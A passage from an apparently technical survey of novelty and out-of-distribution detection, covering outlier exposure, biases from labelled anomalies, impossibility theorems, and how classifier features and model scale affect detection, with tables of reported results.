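The advantage disappeared in most of the larger tests. Wang and colleagues trained bigger networks on photographs from ImageNet and on three specialised collections, of birds, cars and aircraft. The novelties were classes missing from the training data. The auxiliary outliers were either scenes from Places or YFCC15M, about 15 million photographs from Flickr. These are the AUROCs, averaged over an easy and a hard set of new classes:

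| New classes of | No outliers | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 77.7% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Birds | 83.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| Cars | 88.1% | 84.9% | 77.7% |
| Aircraft | 86.6% | 83.8% | 70.4% |

Training on scenes helped slightly with new ImageNet objects and hurt everywhere else. A bird classifier has to distinguish unfamiliar species from the ones it was trained on, and photographs of kitchens and beaches do not train it to do that. More data did not solve the problem either, as the much larger Flickr collection gave the worst results in all four rows.

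Wang and colleagues also tested familiar ImageNet classes in unfamiliar forms. For corrupted photographs, such as blurred ones, the AUROC fell from 67.9% without outliers to 61.8% with Places and 64.1% with YFCC15M. For drawings and other artistic versions, it fell from 86.7% to 80.5% with Places and 82.0% with YFCC15M. Over all these tests, the individual scores average 82.7% without outliers, 79.1% with Places and 74.0% with YFCC15M. The paper prints lower averages of 78.9% for Places and 71.5% for YFCC15M, which do not match its individual scores.

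Their explanation is that outlier exposure works when the auxiliary outliers resemble the test novelties. To check this, they measured how far each novel image was from its nearest auxiliary images in feature space and averaged these distances over the dataset. AUROC fell as the average distance grew, on both small and large benchmarks. The images most similar to a test novelty generally came from the auxiliary set on the small benchmarks, but often came from the normal data on the large ones.

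Novelties close to the auxiliary images may also be far from the normal ones, and therefore easy to detect with any training, so distance alone doesn't prove the point. A better check is to keep the test the same and change the auxiliary set. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M on the small benchmarks, the detector did no better, despite training on far more outliers.

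### Widening the auxiliary data

If developers can't find outliers that resemble those the detector will be used on, they can try to train it on a wider range of outliers. *W-DOE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this by perturbing the network's weights during training, which has the same effect as transforming its input. For example, if a layer multiplies brightness by 2, changing the weight to 2.2 gives the same output as leaving it at 2 and making the image 10% brighter. Small changes to many weights can imitate much more complicated transformations without generating new pictures.

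The method then searches for the transformed outliers that would help the network most and trains on those. It limits the search using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one dataset would have to move to turn it into another. The team prove that wider coverage reduces the estimation error on real novelties, and report better results than earlier methods on a range of standard tests.

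However, the guarantee depends on how well the auxiliary data cover the novelty, and developers cannot check this for a novelty they have not seen. The new outliers are also transformations of the old ones. Transforming landscape images might produce something that resembles an unfamiliar species of bird, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

### When examples of one kind hide another

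The auxiliary sets in outlier exposure contain thousands of kinds of image. Developers who have collected real faults or attacks may have examples of only one or two kinds, which can make the bias much stronger. Ye and colleagues compared detectors trained on normal data alone with versions also trained on labelled anomalies from a single class.

Their main pair was Deep SVDD and Deep SAD. Deep SVDD trains a network to place normal cases close to a central point in feature space and uses the distance from that point as the novelty score. Deep SAD does the same but also pushes the labelled anomalies away from the centre. The normal data were 6,000 pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The threshold always allowed false alarms on 5% of normal pictures. The table gives the share of each class that the detectors caught, averaged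 over 100 runs:

| Test class | No examples | Examples of shirts | Examples of sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% |

Shirts look much like tops, so the network had to change its features a lot to separate them, and nothing in the training required it to keep boots far from the centre. Sneakers already look different from tops, so the network could move them away from the centre without changing much else. Ye and colleagues conclude that labelled anomalies are riskier when they resemble the normal data. These are also the examples developers would most like to use, because a detector trained only on normal data misses nearly all of them.

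The loss came from a change in the score rather than from the threshold, since the false-positive rate was 5% throughout. If a quarter of all cases were novel, training on shirts would lower precision from 86% to 66% if all the novelties were boots, but raise it from 46% to 86% if they were all pullovers.

The damage occurs in more than one type of detector. An ordinary autoencoder caught 59% of trousers and 82% of sandals, but a version trained with labelled shirts caught 7% and 46%. Goel and colleagues trained their visual detector's autoencoder on normal pictures alone, so this bias did not contribute to the detector's drop in precision.

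An anomaly's similarity to the training examples only roughly predicts whether training will help or hurt its detection. Ye and colleagues found that dresses and bags were equally similar to shirts when compared by pixels, but training on shirts improved the detection of dresses and worsened the detection of bags. Results for a single class can also vary widely between runs. After training on shirts, the results for boots had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

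### A boundary that lets another type through

An invented example shows how a detector can lose an ability. Suppose a factory monitors the temperature and vibration of its machines. For normal machines, the two readings vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three faults each shift one reading by three standard deviations: overheating raises the temperature, a loose bearing raises the vibration, and a failed heater lowers the temperature.

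A detector trained only on normal data raises an alarm when a machine's readings are more than a distance of 2.45 from the average in any direction, which gives false alarms on 5% of normal machines. A second detector also trains on examples of overheating. Vibration doesn't help it tell overheating machines from normal ones, so it learns to ignore vibration and raises an alarm when the temperature exceeds 1.64, again with 5% false alarms. A third detector trains on examples of both overheating and loose bearings, and raises an alarm when either reading exceeds 1.95.

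| Machines | Normal data only | Trained on overheating | Trained on overheating and loose bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Overheating | 77% | 91% | 86% |
| Loose bearing | 77% | 5% | 86% |
| Failed heater | 77% | 0% | 3% |

Training on examples of overheating improves the detection of overheating by 14 points, but the detector can then no longer distinguish a machine with a loose bearing from a normal one. If a quarter of all machines had loose bearings, only a quarter of its alarms would be right, the same as if it raised alarms at random. Adding examples of loose bearings to the training data fixes this problem, but the detector then barely detects a failed heater because it has learnt to respond only to high readings.

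### Seen and unseen kinds

A single score for all anomalies can hide this trade-off. *Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes two common ways to test detectors trained on labelled anomalies. In the "general" setting, the training examples are a random sample of all the anomalies, so the test mostly contains more anomalies of the same kinds. In the "hard" setting, the training examples all come from one class. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026), on defects in industrial parts, goes further by excluding the seen kinds from the test.

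Ye and colleagues published results for every class, so it is possible to average the unseen ones. The next table does this for Deep SVDD and Deep SAD on clothes, satellite images of soil, and recordings of radio signals that include attacks. Each cell gives the share caught without and then with the examples:

| Normal data | Examples | Seen kind | Unseen kinds, average | Unseen kind that did worst |
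|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tops | Shirts | 9% → 71% | 38% → 40% | Boots, 92% → 29% |
| Tops | Sneakers | 55% → 100% | 32% → 45% | Trousers, 32% → 31% |
| Very damp grey soil | Damp grey soil | 12% → 81% | 62% → 71% | Soil with stubble, 40% → 19% |
| Very damp grey soil | Red soil | 69% → 100% | 48% → 67% | Cotton crop, 96% → 100% |
| Normal radio use | Narrowband attack | 3% → 99% | 67% → 60% | Blocked wideband attack, 99% → 38% |
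| Normal radio use | Wideband attack | 99% → 100% | 35% → 36% | Second narrowband attack, 2% → 3% |

In every row, detectors scored 10 to 64 points higher after training on the kind of anomaly they had seen than on the average unseen kind. Training still raised the unseen average in five of the six rows, though by only one or two points in two of them. In the three rows where the examples resembled the normal data, at least one unseen kind became much harder to detect. An attacker who knew that a network had been trained on narrowband attacks would be more likely to evade detection with a wideband one.

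Developers can also favour the seen kind of anomaly without noticing when they choose which version of a network to keep. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, using anomalies in graphs, such as graphs of products linked by joint purchases. Their detectors trained on 50 labelled anomalies of one class, and performance changed from one pass through the data to the next. A developer would keep the version that does best on held-out anomalies of the seen class, but researchers often report the version that does best on the test itself.

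On a graph of photographic products, reporting the best test result for a detector called OUTPOST raised its AUROC from 79.1% to 87.0%. On unseen classes alone, the gain was 17.8 points. Some of the gain comes from picking the highest point of a fluctuating curve, but the larger gain on unseen classes suggests that anomalies of the seen class are a poor guide to which version will detect the others well. Hossain and colleagues also compared OUTPOST with two earlier detectors and found that scoring only unseen classes changed which detector ranked first on two of four graphs.

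Hossain and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how benchmarks define an anomaly. In five of their eight graphs, the anomalies are small ordinary classes that researchers relabelled as anomalous. OUTPOST trains partly on its own confident predictions about unlabelled cases, and this step raised its AUROC by 3.8 to 6.5 points on three of those five graphs. On the three graphs with real fraud, the step brought no measurable gain, and removing it improved the results on two. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a relabelled class forms a neat cluster, so confident predictions about it are mostly right, whereas real fraud need not cluster.

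The labels in the fraud graphs don't distinguish kinds of fraud, so the graphs can't be used to test whether training on one kind helps against another. The evidence about unseen classes therefore comes only from artificial anomalies.

### When examples help

Training on a variety of example anomalies helps, as tuning on a variety does. Ye and colleagues also trained Deep SAD on an equal mix of shirts and sneakers. In every comparison, the same seven classes were new to the detector. On average, it caught 35% of the items in those classes with no examples, 44% with shirts, 50% with sneakers and 66% with both. Adding sneakers prevented most of the harm done by training on shirts alone, and raised the share of boots caught from 29% to 95%. However, trousers do not look much like shirts or sneakers, and the mix lowered the share of them caught from 32% to 5%.

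Examples are most likely to help when they cover many kinds of anomaly and some of those kinds resemble what the detector will meet. They are less likely to do harm when they differ clearly from the normal data. Developers can't confirm the resemblance in advance because they don't know which novelties the detector will meet. They can look for warning signs by leaving each kind of example out of training in turn and checking whether the detector catches less of that kind than one built from normal data alone. If it does, training on examples could also make the detector worse at catching a novelty they don't know about.

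Developers could also keep both detectors and divide the permitted false alarms between them. In the factory example, the normal-data detector and the one trained on overheating could each have a stricter threshold that gives false alarms on 2.5% of normal machines, so together they would give false alarms on at most 5%. They would catch at least 85% of overheating machines, compared with 77% for the normal-data detector alone. They would also catch at least 68% of machines with a loose bearing or a failed heater. That is 9 points fewer than the normal-data detector catches alone, but the trained detector alone catches only 5% of machines with a loose bearing and none with a failed heater.

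## Can any detector be good against every novelty?

No detector that scores one case at a time can be good against every possible novelty. Even a detector with a perfect model of the normal data becomes less sensitive to some kinds of change when it is made more sensitive to others. In the earlier factory example, a detector trained on overheating stopped flagging loose bearings. Each machine in that example had only two readings, and the problem gets worse with more readings.

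### One novelty, several detectors

Suppose each machine has d sensors instead of two. Normal readings still vary independently, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The novelty, like overheating in that example, raises only the first reading, by an average of 3. Every detector below has a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of normal machines.

A detector that uses only the first reading needs a threshold of 1.645, because 5% of a standard bell curve lies above that point. If Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z, the detector's true-positive rate is

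T = Φ(3 − 1.645) = Φ(1.355) = 91%

No detector with a 5% false-positive rate can do better against this novelty. If the developers don't know whether the reading will rise or fall, they need thresholds at +1.96 and −1.96, and T drops to 85%. A detector that uses only the second reading catches 5%, the same as its false-positive rate.

Measuring the distance from the centre seems safer, since a shift in any reading increases it. The squared distance is the sum of the squared readings. On normal machines, it averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d), and the novelty adds 9 to the average.

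- With two readings, the threshold is 5.99, the square of the 2.45 in the factory example, and 77% of novel machines exceed it, as before.
- With 100 readings, the threshold is 124.3. Novel machines have an average of 109 and a standard deviation of 15.4, so the threshold is one standard deviation above their average, and only 16% exceed it.

The other 99 readings add so much ordinary variation that they hide the shift. For each detector, the table also gives the precision if a quarter of all machines are novel:

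| Detector | Novelties caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, rises only | 91% | 86% |
| First reading, rises and falls | 85% | 85% |
| Distance, 2 readings | 77% | 84% |
| Distance, 10 readings | 49% | 77% |
| Distance, 100 readings | 16% | 51% |
| Second reading only | 5% | 25% |

More normal training data would not improve any of these figures, because the thresholds already assume that the developers know the normal distribution exactly.

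Other detectors for the 100 readings do better against some novelties and worse against others. One could raise an alarm when any single reading exceeds 3.28, and another when the average of all the readings exceeds 0.16. Both give 5% false alarms. The last column below is for a novelty that raises every reading by 0.3, which moves the machine as far from the centre as a shift of 3 in one reading.

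| Detector | First reading up by 3 | Second reading up by 3 | All readings up by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 91% | 5% | 9% |
| Highest reading | 42% | 42% | 13% |
| Average reading | 9% | 9% | 91% |
| Distance | 16% | 16% | 16% |

### A limit on how far sensitivity can spread

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a general version of this trade-off. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data come from a stated distribution, and its power is its true-positive rate. Janssen's setting allows any shift in the average of Gaussian data, as long as the spread stays the same. Take a set of directions at right angles to one another, such as the separate sensors. In each direction, find the largest difference between the test's power and its false-positive rate α for shifts of up to K standard deviations. Then, for any test at all,

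sum of the squared differences ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

With α at 5% and shifts of up to one standard deviation, the limit is 0.082. The best possible test for a single direction has a power of 26%. This is a gain of 21 points over α, which uses 0.044 of the limit. Two such gains would need 0.088, so no test can have the best possible power in two directions.

The limit is much looser for large shifts. At three standard deviations it would allow the best possible power in more than 500 directions, so it does not explain the poor results with 100 sensors. It matters again when there are many more readings, such as the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour picture. If those numbers behaved like independent sensors, no detector could catch more than 40% of shifts of three standard deviations, averaged over all 3,072.

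Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, studied tests designed to have the best possible worst case over d dimensions. The shift these tests need to reach a given power grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, so 16 times as many dimensions require about twice the shift. Likewise, to catch 77% of novelties, the distance detector needs a shift of 3 with two readings and about 6.2 with 100.

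Combining several cases makes small shifts easier to detect. Averaging readings from nine machines with the same fault makes a shift of 1 as visible as a shift of 3 in one machine. But combining cases does not remove the trade-off, because the same limit applies to the combined data, with K measured on the new scale.

### Novelties that leave the scores unchanged

The limit on shifts applies to Gaussian data. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a limit for almost any normal data and any score calculated from a single case. Their proof assumes only that, over some range of scores that normal data produce, different cases can have the same score. There is then always a novelty whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of normal data. At every threshold, the detector flags the same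 share of these novel cases as of normal ones, so its precision equals the base rate.

The proof constructs such a novelty by taking cases that share a score and making some of them more common and others less common. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian readings and a detector that scores each case by its probability density, which here depends only on the distance from the centre. They construct two novelties that leave the distances unchanged:

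- **Matching signs.** Whenever one reading is positive and the other negative, the novelty flips the sign of the second. Every resulting case could also occur in normal data, where half of all cases have matching signs. The best possible detector with 5% false alarms would catch only 10% of these novelties.
- **Equal readings.** The novelty moves each case to a point at the same distance where the two readings are equal. The density detector is no better than chance, but a detector that checked for equal readings would catch every case with practically no false alarms.

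The theorem therefore covers both novelties that nobody could reliably detect from one case and novelties that a different score would easily detect. Collecting more cases would help detect the matching signs, since ten matches in a row have a probability of about 0.1% in normal data. It would not help a detector that kept only the distances, because their distribution would stay the same however many cases it collected.

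Zhang and colleagues attribute the best-known failures on real images to errors in the models rather than to the limit their theorem describes. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 often give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles they were trained on. House numbers probably could not occur in the CIFAR-10 data, so a perfect model would give them a density of zero and detect them all. But a tiny error is enough to rank them above the normal pictures. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal pictures and 100 novel ones. A model that wrongly gives the novel pictures 0.01% of the total probability, split equally, makes each of them slightly more likely than any normal picture.

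*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) offers another explanation. In high dimensions, the densest region can contain almost no data. With 100 sensors, a machine whose readings are all exactly 0 has the highest possible density, yet normal machines are nearly always about 10 units from the centre. The paper therefore proposes flagging cases outside the "typical set", where nearly all the data lie. Zhang and colleagues object that many other sets are just as small and contain just as much of the probability, so choosing this one is arbitrary. Their theorem also applies to a typicality score, because it is still a single number.

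### What normal examples can teach

Real developers have to estimate the normal distribution from examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when this is enough in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They consider a set of possible situations, each with one source of normal data and one of novelties. Detection is learnable if a single training method, using only normal examples, approaches the lowest possible error in every situation as the number of examples grows. The lowest possible error is the lowest that any decision rule available to the method could achieve in that situation.

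If the set includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable unless the available rules all flag the same cases. This is because normal and novel cases can overlap. Suppose a tenth of normal pictures and a tenth of novel ones are completely black. Letting the black ones pass causes fewer errors if novelties make up less than half of all pictures, and flagging them causes fewer errors if novelties make up more than half. The normal examples are identical in both situations, so no number of them can show which rule is better.

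Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- For every possible case, at least one available rule would flag it.
- There is no limit to how many different cases a rule can accept as normal.
- The rules have a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many cases they can label in every possible way.

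Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which makes learning possible in ordinary classification but is part of the reason it fails here. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so evaluating detectors without a threshold does not solve the problem.

They also prove that detection is learnable in some settings. For large enough networks of a standard type, when normal and novel inputs do not overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but a 32-by-32 colour picture has about 10^7398 possible versions. A method that flags everything it has not already seen would succeed only after seeing nearly every normal picture that could occur.

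A more useful positive result applies when there are only finitely many possible sources of normal data and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each normal source, a single rule comes close to the lowest error on the normal data and on every novelty that could accompany it. Ruling out novelties that would require conflicting rules can therefore make detection possible.

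Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examined which other assumptions help. They distinguish between methods that eventually succeed and those for which developers can also say in advance how many examples will be enough:

| Assumption about normal and novel cases | Eventually learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
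|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a fixed distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of one source varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal region has no dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No |

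The gap assumption leads to a simple detector that accepts every case within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never misses a novelty, because every novelty is more than τ from any normal case. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as the training examples fill the normal region.

This can take an impractical number of examples. Suppose the normal data are spread evenly over a ball of radius 2τ. Covering that ball in d dimensions takes at least 2^d balls of radius τ, which is about 10^30 for 100 dimensions. Real data usually vary in far fewer ways than they have measurements, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such structure may explain why detectors work better in practice than the general theorems imply. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable when there is a clear gap between normal data and novelties, but they do not settle when it is learnable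 for novelties that closely resemble normal data. They conclude that no algorithm should be expected to work universally.

### Changes that the features do not record

A detector that calculates its score from a classifier's features gives the same score to any two images with the same features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that was trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. The features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats, because the network's training had not required it to tell them apart. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

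Calculating the score from the logits, which are weighted sums of the features, can lose more information. If a network has 512 features and three classes, there are at least 509 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of detectors that use only logits. If a novelty produces confident logits, such a detector misses it even when the features are unusual in the directions that don't affect the logits.

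To estimate how much the features themselves limit detection, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and novel images. They treat its remaining error on held-out images as irreducible. This estimate is useful, but it isn't a strict limit, because a nonlinear classifier might do better. The linear classifier's accuracy could also be more than a detector meant for any novelty can reach, because a classifier can separate held-out samples of a dataset by recognising that dataset, as the tests in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* showed.

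Even useful features can be hard to exploit. Li and colleagues summarised the features by their main directions of variation and used the novel images to choose how many directions to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 points on average. But with one of the networks, the number that worked best for new classes of object made the detector worse at detecting textures and unfamiliar plants and animals. As with the 100 sensors, irrelevant directions hide the change, and which directions are relevant depends on the novelty.

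A camera or sensor can also fail to record the change. If a novelty appears only when an agent acts, none of its observations will differ before the agent acts.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that better scores and larger networks will not solve the problem. Developers want to know whether an input came from a different source. A feature-based detector instead measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training, and a logit-based detector measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Either detector can therefore miss an input from a new source or flag one from a familiar source.

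Normal images can make a classifier unsure. For example, a photograph of a cat and a dog fits two classes, even if it comes from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues restricted the normal ImageNet photographs to those that fit several classes, logit-based detectors distinguished them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Novel images can also produce confident predictions. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, logit-based detectors on average missed more than 60% of novelties when their thresholds allowed 5% false alarms. In a test with text, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse, missing at least 92% of examples from two other language datasets at the same false-alarm rate.

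Some remedies measure how much of the classifier's uncertainty comes from having seen too little data, often by comparing several networks. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty should disappear as normal training data grows, although novelties will still exist. In one of their tests, detection got worse with more normal data.

Estimating the density of normal data doesn't fully answer the developers' question either. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a case is novel depends on how likely it is under both sources:

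odds that x is novel = (b / (1 − b)) × p(x | novel) / p(x | normal)

Here b is the base rate. A model of normal data supplies only the denominator of the last fraction. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal readings average 0, novel ones average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives an AUROC of 85.5%, but a model that wrongly places the normal average far below 0 gives 92.1%, because it treats higher readings as more novel.

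The absurd model does better because it assumes the correct direction for the novelty. If novel readings instead averaged −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the perfect model's would still be 85.5%. The best score therefore depends on the novelty, but this does not make a worse model of normal data a better choice when developers don't know what to expect.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend the ratio in the formula as a principled method. The method requires developers to supply a stand-in for the novel source, such as a model of general images. How well the detector works depends on how well the stand-in represents the novelties the detector will encounter.

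Vishnu Bindu Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* partly answers Li and colleagues, because some apparent failures come from mistakes in the test. In the document benchmark where a supposedly novel class had leaked into the normal data, one detector had an AUROC of 32.6%. After Balachandran removed that class from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 91.1%. On four classes truly absent from training, the best detector still scored 5 to 10 points below a classifier given the labels, but its AUROC was 89% to 94% on three of them and 86% on the fourth.

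A detector can therefore be useful even if it measures something other than novelty, as long as what it measures correlates with novelty in the cases where it is used. Li and colleagues' argument is strongest for novelties that share the features of a known class, such as the dogs that looked like cats. It does not show that detectors always fail when they measure something other than novelty.

### Different novelties with the same scores

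A single score can also be good for detecting novelty but poor for identifying its kind. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The novelties included flipped pictures, pictures altered to fool the classifier, butterflies and handwritten digits. Most detectors distinguished novel pictures from normal ones well, but different kinds of novelty had heavily overlapping scores, and identifying the kind from the score was much less accurate.

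This overlap makes it harder for an agent to choose a response, since the agent may need to discard a corrupted image but learn from a picture of a new object. The overlap does not lower precision, because an alarm is correct whichever novelty caused it.

Jaziri and colleagues extend the theorem of Zhang and colleagues by proving that several different novelties can all have the same score distribution as normal data. Their method, DISC, uses many measurements instead of one. It adds different amounts of noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares the results with the original in several ways. They report that DISC detects novelties at least as well as leading methods and can also identify the kind of novelty.

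More measurements leave fewer novelties undetectable, but some remain. The theorem's construction also works for a list of scores, as long as different cases can have identical lists. With the 100 sensors, keeping every reading would lose no information, but the developers would still have to decide which combinations of readings should raise an alarm, and they would again face the trade-off between novelties.

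### When an assumption about novelties is worth making

The impossibility theorems allow for novelties designed to exploit a detector's weaknesses, but real novelties usually have causes that limit their form. For example, an overheating machine affects the sensors near the heat, and a new object in a game has edges and colours and stays in one place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should state which novelties matter before comparing detectors. Janssen similarly advises statisticians to find out which changes a test detects best and to choose a test that suits their priorities.

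An assumption can be worth making even if it is often wrong. Suppose engineers expect a fault to shift one of ten sensors out of the 100, by 3 as before. A distance detector that uses only those ten catches 49% of faults if the engineers are right and 5% if they are wrong. One that uses all 100 catches 16% either way. The ten-sensor detector catches more faults on average if the engineers are right more than about a quarter of the time.

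The engineers could check this against earlier faults that they didn't use to choose the sensors. If eight of ten kinds of fault had affected one of the chosen sensors, the 95% confidence interval for the share would be 44% to 97%, well above a quarter. This treats past faults as a random sample of the kinds that will occur later, which may be reasonable for wear in a machine, but not for attacks by someone who knows which sensors the detector uses.

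Other assumptions are easier to disprove than to confirm. One novelty closer than τ to the normal data shows that the assumed gap does not always exist, but no number of distant ones can show that it does, because the next could be closer. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption that house numbers could never occur in the CIFAR-10 data reasonable but untestable, because no finite sample can show that something has a probability of exactly zero.

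## Do newer and larger pretrained models close the gap?

Newer and larger models miss fewer novelties, but they don't close the gap between known and unknown ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which link images to text, with thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of normal images. The detectors missed an average of 13.8% of novel images when they had the true names of the novelties, and 58.6% when they used names generated by a language model instead.

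### Does a more accurate classifier detect more?

A classifier that is better at recognizing its normal classes might also be better at detecting novelties. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested this with 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The versions shared an architecture and the ImageNet training images, and differed only in training method. The study ran 21 detectors on each version, using eight sets of novelties ranging from close relatives of ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

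ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of images correctly with its original training recipe. Among versions with accuracy up to that level, the more accurate ones detected novelties better, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. Among versions above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08. Most of the less accurate versions were adversarially trained, which sacrifices some accuracy to resist images designed to fool the classifier. The positive correlation therefore mostly reflects how poorly those versions detect novelties. The negative correlation is so weak that the advanced recipes are, on average, better described as unhelpful than as harmful.

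Some detectors did get much worse. Training recipes such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, compress the features and bring the highest logits of normal and novel images closer together. Detectors that rely on those logits, or on a few very strong features, then have less signal for telling the two apart.

Higher classifier accuracy can also raise the AUROC without making novelties easier to recognise. For the detector that uses the classifier's highest class probability, the AUROC was 90.7% against normal images that the classifier got right, but 67.7% against those it got wrong. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. If both AUROCs stayed the same, an increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise the overall AUROC from 86.1% to 88.4%. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from several layers of the network, scored 89.7% against both groups, so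 the same increase in accuracy would not change its overall AUROC.

No detector was best for every version. The combination of training recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. SCALE, which reshapes the features before scoring, had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely. GRAM came second with 6.5 and was more consistent. SCALE, ASH and ReAct did best or nearly best with the original recipe, which researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. Developers can therefore fit a detector too closely to one network, as well as to their example novelties.

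### Choosing a detector from the network alone

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also changed the architecture. They compared 22 scores on a small convolutional network, VGG-13, and on a vision transformer that they fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They used four collections of normal images and three training methods, and grouped six novelty datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the normal data.

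On VGG-13, logit-based scores did best with near novelties, and scores based on distances to classes or to the boundaries between them did best with far ones. On the transformer, no score was consistently best for near novelties. For the other two groups, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an image's features fell outside the main directions of variation in the normal data.

As a classifier trains, the features of each class tend to cluster around their average, and the classifier's weights line up with those averages. This pattern was much stronger in VGG-13 than in the transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this pattern to predict which detectors would suit a new network, without any example novelties for it. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network.

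The result was a shortlist of about eight detectors for each version of ResNet-18. The best detector on the list fell short of the best of all 22 by 55% to 80% less than the strongest single detector did. That comparison favors the list, because only the best of its eight detectors counts. Compared with random lists of the same size, the shortfall was 36% smaller for near and middle novelties and 65% smaller for far ones. Developers would still have to choose a detector from the list. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted lists did about as well as random ones.

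### Larger networks and harder novelties

Rozumnyi and colleagues found their novelties among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, some of which belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original labellers had called an electric ray. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 images without a class. Annotators examined these using image searches and a language model, and identified 655 as specific things outside the 1,000 classes.

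These images were collected in the same way as the normal ones, so a detector can't find them by recognising that they come from a different dataset, as Lee and Kang's tuned detectors could. The table shows four of the eight image classifiers tested, at a 5% false alarm rate. The precision figures are calculated from the detection and false alarm rates, assuming that 25% of images are novel.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Novelties missed | Precision |
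|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 84.9% | 80.2% | 57% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 198 million | 90.3% | 67.8% | 68% |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | 91.5% | 65.0% | 70% |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | 90.1% | 64.4% | 70% |

DINOv3-7B has about 260 times as many parameters as ResNet50, but a detector using it still missed nearly two-thirds of the novelties. Each figure comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on this test with that network, so developers who had to choose a detector beforehand would probably do worse.

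The choice of novelties mattered more than the choice of network. EVA02-L missed only 16.9% of the novelties in NINCO, another hand-checked collection. In the 655-image collection, more than half of the images show close relatives of an ImageNet class, such as a different breed or species, and all 655 had passed ImageNet's original human checks. The training images went through the same checks, so similar mistakes among them may have taught the networks to accept some of these novelties. Results on this collection are a better guide to performance on very difficult novelties than on typical ones.

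### How words become a novelty score

A vision-language model has one encoder for images and another for text, and it places a picture near the words that describe it. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how such a model can classify pictures without training on any normal images. The developer supplies the names of the known classes, and the model assigns each picture the most similar name.

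The simplest detectors compare a picture only with the known names. Others add a list of names for things that might turn up. For each name, the detector calculates a weight from its similarity to the picture:

weight = exp(similarity / 0.01)

novelty score = total weight of the imagined names / total weight of all names

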